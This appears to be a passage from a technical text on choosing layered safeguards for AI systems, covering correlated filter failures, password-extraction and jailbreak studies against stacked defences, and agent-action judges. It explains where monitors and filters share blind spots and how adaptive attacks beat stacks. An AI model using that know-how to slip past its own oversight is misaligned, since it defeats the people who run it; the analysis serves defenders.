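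The model is easy to solve because it has no routes, no choice between targets and no indivisible purchases. It would stay easy with many components if each had its own attacker and two rates, because a sum of convex functions is convex. But if the defender had to buy testing tools whole, and each tool worked on several components, the model would be hard for the same reason as problems with shared safeguards.

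Repairs that cover many attacks are also very useful. Majumdar and Chavan consider a tester who finds one attack at random in each round, possibly one that is already fixed. With 100 possible attacks and a separate repair for each, fixing them all takes about 519 rounds on average. If the attacks fall into ten equal families and one repair fixes a whole family, fixing them all takes about 29 rounds on average. These figures assume that every repair works and no later update undoes it.

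A company can also reduce its risk by using AI less. In Choi's model, a firm chooses how widely to deploy AI, α, and how much to spend on security, d. Both are continuous, and the firm's profit is

$$(g+k)\alpha-\frac{\alpha^2}{2}-\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+d}\,\lambda\alpha g-d$$

where g is the AI's capability, k is how well prepared the firm is to use it, and λ is the size of the loss from a breach. If λg is at least 1, the best security spending is α(√(λg) − 1). Substituting this gives a best level of deployment of g + k + 1 − 2√(λg), as long as that is positive.

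More capable AI can lead a firm to deploy less of it. With k = 5 and λ = 4, raising capability from 1 to 2.25 lowers the best level of deployment from 3 to 2.25. Choi assumes that firms give more capable systems wider access to data and more authority to act, which makes breaches more damaging. If a firm can keep that access limited, better AI no longer leads it to deploy less.

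## Correlated failures and uncertain estimates

So far, we have calculated the risk of a route by multiplying together one fraction for each safeguard on it. This is correct only if the safeguards fail independently and the fractions are accurate. Neither assumption is safe for AI defences, because several filters may run on the same model and few teams know how well any of them works.

### When two safeguards miss the same attacks

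Two safeguards fail *independently* if knowing that an attack got past one does not change the chance that it gets past the other. If they miss shares p₁ and p₂ of attacks, both then miss a share p₁p₂. Their failures are positively *correlated* if both miss the same attack more often than that. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact relation for two safeguards that see the same input:

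$$\Pr(\text{both miss})=p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

where ρ is the correlation between the failures.

In the AI assistant's system, gateway approval (G) misses 40% of attacks and the prompt classifier (P) misses 50%, so if they fail independently, the risk on the prompt route is 0.2. If both run on the same language model and every attack that gets past the gateway also gets past the classifier, together they miss 40%. The correlation between their failures is then 0.82, the highest possible for these two miss rates.

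The prompt route therefore stays at 0.4 even when the defender buys everything. Spending 9 protects no better than spending 5 on G and the hardware key (K). A weaker filter could be a better purchase than P if it failed independently of the gateway. If such a filter used rules, had the same price as P and let through 0.7 of attacks, both the prompt route and the worst-case risk would fall to 0.28.

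Safety engineers often model shared failures as a *common cause*, an event that defeats several barriers at once. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on the Large Hadron Collider, considers a common cause with probability q_cc and two barriers that otherwise fail independently with probabilities q₁ and q₂. The chance that both fail is then

$$q_{cc}+(1-q_{cc})\,q_1q_2$$

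If two barriers each fail once in 100 times and their failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000 times. A common cause that disables both once in 1,000 times raises this to about 11 in 10,000. Barriers that use different technologies, signal paths or power sources are less exposed to such causes.

### How bad can the overlap be?

For n safeguards, the individual miss rates limit the joint miss rate only loosely:

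$$\max\Bigl\{0,\ \sum_{i=1}^n p_i-(n-1)\Bigr\}\ \le\ \Pr(\text{all miss})\ \le\ \min_i p_i$$

These are the *Fréchet inequalities*. At the upper limit, every attack that gets past the strongest safeguard also gets past all the others. For G and P the range is 0 to 0.4, and testing them separately cannot narrow it.

A cautious defender could plan for the upper limit, so that a route is only as safe as the strongest single safeguard on it. This makes the allocation problem easier. To reduce the risk to r, every route needs at least one safeguard that leaves a risk of r or less. If each safeguard acts on one step and unguarded steps always succeed, the cheapest such set of safeguards is a minimum cut, and a program can find the lowest r within the budget by trying each safeguard's fraction as the target. If one safeguard can act on many steps, the problem is again hitting set and remains NP-hard.

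But a defender who follows the cautious plan gives up defence in depth, because the plan assigns no value to a second safeguard unless it is stronger than the first. To justify a second layer, the defender needs evidence about how much the safeguards' failures overlap.

### Why checking pairs is not enough

Measuring the correlation between each pair of safeguards seems the obvious way to get that evidence. Suppose four kinds of attack are equally common, and each of three filters misses two of them.

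| | Filter A misses | Filter B misses | Filter C misses | All three miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First system | 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 | 1 and 4 | Kind 1 (25% of attacks) |
| Second system | 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 | 2 and 3 | Nothing |

In both systems, any two filters share exactly one blind spot, so both filters miss 25% of attacks together. This is the same rate as if they were independent, so every pairwise correlation is zero. Multiplying the miss rates of all three filters gives 12.5%, but this is not the rate at which all three fail together in either system. In the first system, an attacker who discovers kind 1 gets in every time.

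Repeated attempts raise the same difficulty. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* describes two cases in which an average attempt succeeds 10% of the time and any two attempts on the same task, such as breaking into a randomly chosen system, have a correlation of 0.1. In one case, the chance of success varies smoothly between systems and is never zero. In the other, each attempt has a 19% chance of success on about 53% of systems and no chance on the rest. The table gives the paper's *coverage*, the share of systems that an attacker has broken into at least once.

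| Attempts per system | Chance varies, never zero | Some systems never fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 52% | 46% |
| 100 | 90% | 53% |
| No limit | 100% | 52.6% |

For this mean and correlation, these are the highest and lowest possible limits. Testing can't settle which limit applies, because no fixed number of attempts can distinguish a system that never falls from one that falls extremely rarely.

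### Three defences against password thieves

The largest public test of layered language-model defences is a game. Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025), in *Gandalf the Red*, invited players to talk a language model into revealing a password. In just over five weeks in late 2024, 15,448 players sent 279,675 prompts. The researchers assigned each player at random to one of three OpenAI models and one of three applications, and they randomised the order of three defences:

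- a check for forbidden words in the request and for the password in the answer
- a second call to the same language model, asking whether the exchange was an attack
- a long system prompt (the model's standing instructions) on how to protect the password

To compare the defences on identical attacks, Pfister and colleagues sent all three the last prompt from each session in two of the applications. They left out prompts that a much weaker system prompt had already blocked. Of the remaining attacks, 87% were blocked by at least one defence, but only 14.5% were blocked by all three. Each defence blocked some attacks that the other two missed.

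This comparison probably overstates how well the combination works, since players had written each prompt to beat one defence, not all three. The game's last level is a better test because it combined the defences. Everyone who reached it had already beaten the three separately, yet only 2.9% to 6.4% of them won, depending on the application.

The model-based checker did worse than expected. When GPT-3.5 served as both an open-ended chatbot and its checker, the player got the password in 85% of sessions. Pfister and colleagues attribute this partly to using the same model for both jobs, which leaves the chatbot and the checker open to the same attacks.

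Blocking a request whenever any of the three defences flagged it also stopped 38% of a small set of legitimate requests, which the researchers had written to look suspicious. Blocking only when all three flagged it stopped 1% of those requests, but just 15% of attacks. Pfister and colleagues therefore searched for the best rule for combining the verdicts, scoring each rule by a weighted average of the share of attacks blocked and the share of legitimate requests let through.

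| Weight on legitimate requests | Block if any flags | Block if all flag | Best rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.85 |

Three defences can produce eight patterns of verdicts, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules for which patterns to block, few enough to try them all. Deciding each pattern separately is quicker, and it works because the score is a sum over the patterns. A program blocks a pattern if the weighted share of attacks that produce it exceeds the weighted share of legitimate requests that do. This method's advantage grows with each extra defence, which doubles the number of patterns but squares the number of rules.

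### How many layers is a stack worth?

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested filters that approve or block an agent's actions, such as deleting a database. One filter applied 174 fixed text-matching rules, and four others were language models acting as judges. Of 1,119 labelled actions, 560 deserved blocking.

The rules missed 13.4% of these and one judge missed 10.5%. If their misses were independent, both would have missed 1.4%, close to the 1.3% that both did miss. For two judges that each missed 10.5%, independent misses would have meant that both missed 1.1%, but both missed 5.2%.

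Yang converts such results into a number of equivalent independent layers. If the stack misses a share P of attacks and g is the geometric mean of its members' miss rates, the number is

$$n=\frac{\ln P}{\ln g}$$

For the two judges this is ln 0.052 / ln 0.105, or about 1.3. The next table also counts passing an action to a human reviewer as a miss.

| Stack | Equivalent independent layers |
|---|---|
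| Any two judges | 1.22 to 1.44 |
| All four judges | 1.65 |
| Rules and one judge | 1.86 to 2.09 |
| Rules and all four judges | 2.77 |

The last figure is very uncertain because only two actions got past the whole stack. Yang does not claim to have proved that the rules and the judges are independent, and no attacker adapted to the filters. Even if the rules are independent of the judges, they can still perform poorly. They missed 53% of a set of cloud-computing actions that they did not target.

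A filter's own accuracy was a poor guide to how much it added to the other filters. New rules for cloud systems cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but they caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed. A defender who ranked purchases by solo accuracy would have paid for that upgrade without improving a defense that already included three judges.

### When attackers target the whole stack

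Alotaibi and Ahmed used attackers that adapt. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an older open model, and ran an automated search for prompts that would make it produce harmful answers. The strongest safeguard, a separate guard model, let through only 3% of attempts. They then removed it to test the other six together.

Individually, the six safeguards let through between 65% and 75% of attempts. Multiplying these rates gives a prediction that about 14% would get past all six. A less naive prediction is 47%, the share of harmful requests for which the search beat every safeguard separately. When the search attacked all six together, it succeeded 57% of the time. The researchers also tested four pairs, and none did better than its stronger member alone.

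The guard model's effectiveness depended on the attack. A second search method, in which a language model rewrote its own prompts, got past the guard 19% of the time with a thirtieth of the search effort. Any single figure for a safeguard's effectiveness should therefore be reported with the attack used to measure it.

Testing safeguards one at a time also gives a poor estimate of false alarms. When the seven safeguards were tested separately, 60% of a set of harmless requests were refused in at least one test, but the full stack refused 83%. Some safeguards change the prompt or the model's instructions, so together they caused refusals that none caused alone.

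It is unclear why the failures overlap. Some attacks may be hard for any filter to stop, in which case buying a different product would not help much. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment, differences in how easily the undefended model complied with each request accounted for 71% of the average correlation among the six weaker safeguards. Yang's estimates of the share due to difficulty range from 32% to 62%, depending on the method.

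Buying from different suppliers does not reliably prevent correlated failures either. Yang found no clear benefit from mixing judges from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two models from different companies, with no publicly known link, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the benchmark questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also tended to share more errors. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) raise the same concern about training methods and compare seven alignment techniques to see which of seven failure modes they share.

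### What correlation does to the algorithms

Greedy selection keeps its guarantee against attackers who do not react. Suppose a team replays a sample of recorded attacks against every safeguard. A portfolio stops an attack if at least one of its safeguards does, so choosing the portfolio is a covering problem. The number of attacks stopped is submodular however the failures overlap. If all safeguards cost the same, the greedy algorithm still stops at least 63% as many of these attacks as the best portfolio within the budget, provided that each step adds the safeguard that stops the most attacks the current portfolio misses. The guarantee also requires that the safeguards do not interfere with one another, unlike those in Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack.

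Correlated failures are harder to handle when the attacker chooses a route. Suppose the defender describes the correlation as a list of scenarios, each with a probability and a set of safeguards that fail. A route's chance of success is the total probability of the scenarios in which every safeguard on it fails. Lin and colleagues' hidden-sensor problem involves the same calculation, with random sensor placements as the scenarios. Finding the attacker's best route is therefore NP-hard when there are many scenarios, even for a fixed portfolio, but manageable when there are few.

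### Many attackers against many layers

Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, asks what happens if AI lets attackers make enormous numbers of attempts that are all different. Copies of a worm usually all fail or all succeed against a given target, but varied attempts give the attacker many separate chances. If each of n defences fails with probability p, the chance that at least one of N attempts beats them all is

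$$L=1-(1-p^n)^N\approx Np^n$$

where the approximation holds when Npⁿ is small. Ten defences that each fail 43% of the time keep this chance at about 0.1% against five attempts. With 25 such defences, the chance is still below 0.1% against a million attempts. The number of defences needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of attempts.

The result holds only if the defences fail independently. If a shared weakness lets one attempt in 100,000 past every defence, a million varied attempts will almost certainly include a success, however many layers there are. Since Yang's four judges were equivalent to only 1.65 independent layers, a defender can't find n by counting products.

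Lohn also considers attackers who learn. Once such an attacker beats a defence, it stays beaten, but each failed attempt carries a probability d of detection, which ends the campaign. Breaking n defences takes n(1 − p)/p failed attempts on average, and Lohn uses this average to calculate the chance of staying undetected:

$$(1-d)^{\,n(1-p)/p}$$

With 15 defences, p and d both 5%, and 100,000 attackers, the formula gives less than a 5% chance that anyone succeeds.

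This is far too optimistic, because lucky attackers need far fewer attempts than average. An attacker who is about as likely to beat a defence as to be detected has a p/(p + d − pd) chance, or 51%, of getting past it unseen. About one attacker in 22,000 would then get past all 15 defences, and the chance that at least one of 100,000 succeeds is 99%. Reducing that chance below 5% takes 22 defences. Lohn's broader conclusion still holds, since the number of defences needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of attackers.

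Detection during repeated attempts seems to help in practice. Pfister and colleagues studied players whose winning prompt had escaped all three defences. Ending a session after three flagged prompts would have stopped 75% of these attacks, because the same players had set off the defences earlier. But the rule also cuts off some legitimate users.

### When the estimates are wrong

Even with independent safeguards, the defender has to estimate how effective each one is. Malacaria and Zhang consider it infeasible to determine a security control's exact effectiveness. Showing with 95% confidence that a stack misses fewer than one attack in 10,000 takes about 30,000 independent trials without a miss.

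Small errors in the estimates can change which portfolio is best. With a budget of 6, the AI assistant's owner can buy G and K, which leaves a risk of 0.4, or K and both filters, which leaves a risk of 0.5. The first choice is better only if gateway approval really leaves less risk than the worse of the two filters does.

*Robust optimisation* seeks a plan that does well across a range of possible inputs. For example, gateway approval might leave between 0.3 and 0.6 of the risk and each filter between 0.4 and 0.55, while the hardware key's figure is reliable. *Regret* is how much a portfolio's risk exceeds the lowest risk the defender could have achieved by knowing the true values.

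| Portfolio | Risk from the original estimates | Highest possible risk | Largest possible regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| G, K | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| K, F, P | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.25 |

A defender who wants the lowest guaranteed risk should buy the filters, while one who wants to minimise regret should buy gateway approval. Defenders who use robust optimisation must still decide which goal matters more.

Minimizing regret is also harder than minimizing the highest possible risk. Risk is highest when every safeguard is as weak as its range allows, so the defender can use those values and solve the ordinary problem once. Calculating regret requires finding the best portfolio for each possible set of true values, and each of those searches can be NP-hard.

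Assuming that every estimate is wrong in the worst direction can be too cautious. A milder approach assumes that at most k estimates are wrong. If each safeguard has its own step, a program can make k + 1 copies of the attack graph and let the attacker move to the next copy whenever a safeguard turns out to be weak. The attacker's best route is still a shortest path, so the integer program from the Khouzani method works on the new graph, which is k + 1 times as large.

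*Socially Optimal IT Investment for Cybersecurity* uses an ellipsoidal range, which also excludes the case where every input takes its worst value at once. The study divides money between preventing breaches and detecting and containing them. Prevention took most of a tight budget, and larger budgets shifted the balance towards detection and containment. Of three sources of uncertainty, the effectiveness of prevention had the greatest impact. Organisations without their own data might start from published security standards, as *Robust Optimization of IT Security Safeguards Using Standard Security Data* (Schilling, 2017) proposes.

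Stackelberg games that are otherwise easy to solve can become hard when both players dislike uncertain payoffs. Sinha (2026) proves in *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* that even an approximate solution is then NP-hard to find. A cautious attacker may prefer to mix several actions, so it is no longer enough to solve one linear program for each single-action response.

### Is an exact optimum worth computing?

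A simple bound shows how much precision the estimates can support. Suppose the estimated risk of every portfolio is within a factor E of its true risk. Let Ŝ be the portfolio with the lowest estimated risk R̂, and S* the one with the lowest true risk R. Then

$$R(\hat S)\ \le\ E\,\hat R(\hat S)\ \le\ E\,\hat R(S^*)\ \le\ E^2R(S^*)$$

With E = 1.5, an exact solution to the estimated problem can have up to 2.25 times the lowest true risk. Stopping the solver at a portfolio within 5% of the estimated optimum raises this limit only to 2.36 times. Errors also multiply along a route, so if the fraction left by each of three safeguards is 15% higher than estimated, the route's true risk is 1.52 times the estimate.

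The last few per cent of improvement are therefore rarely worth hours of computing. A good solver is still worth using, because a poor method can produce errors much larger than those in the estimates. In the AI assistant's system, for example, every portfolio without the hardware key has a risk of 1, however well the other safeguards work.

A fast solver also lets the defender repeat the calculation with different estimates and see which purchases change. With a budget of 6, the hardware key is in the best portfolio for all estimates in the ranges above, so the company can buy it immediately. It can then test gateway approval and the filters before deciding how to spend the rest.
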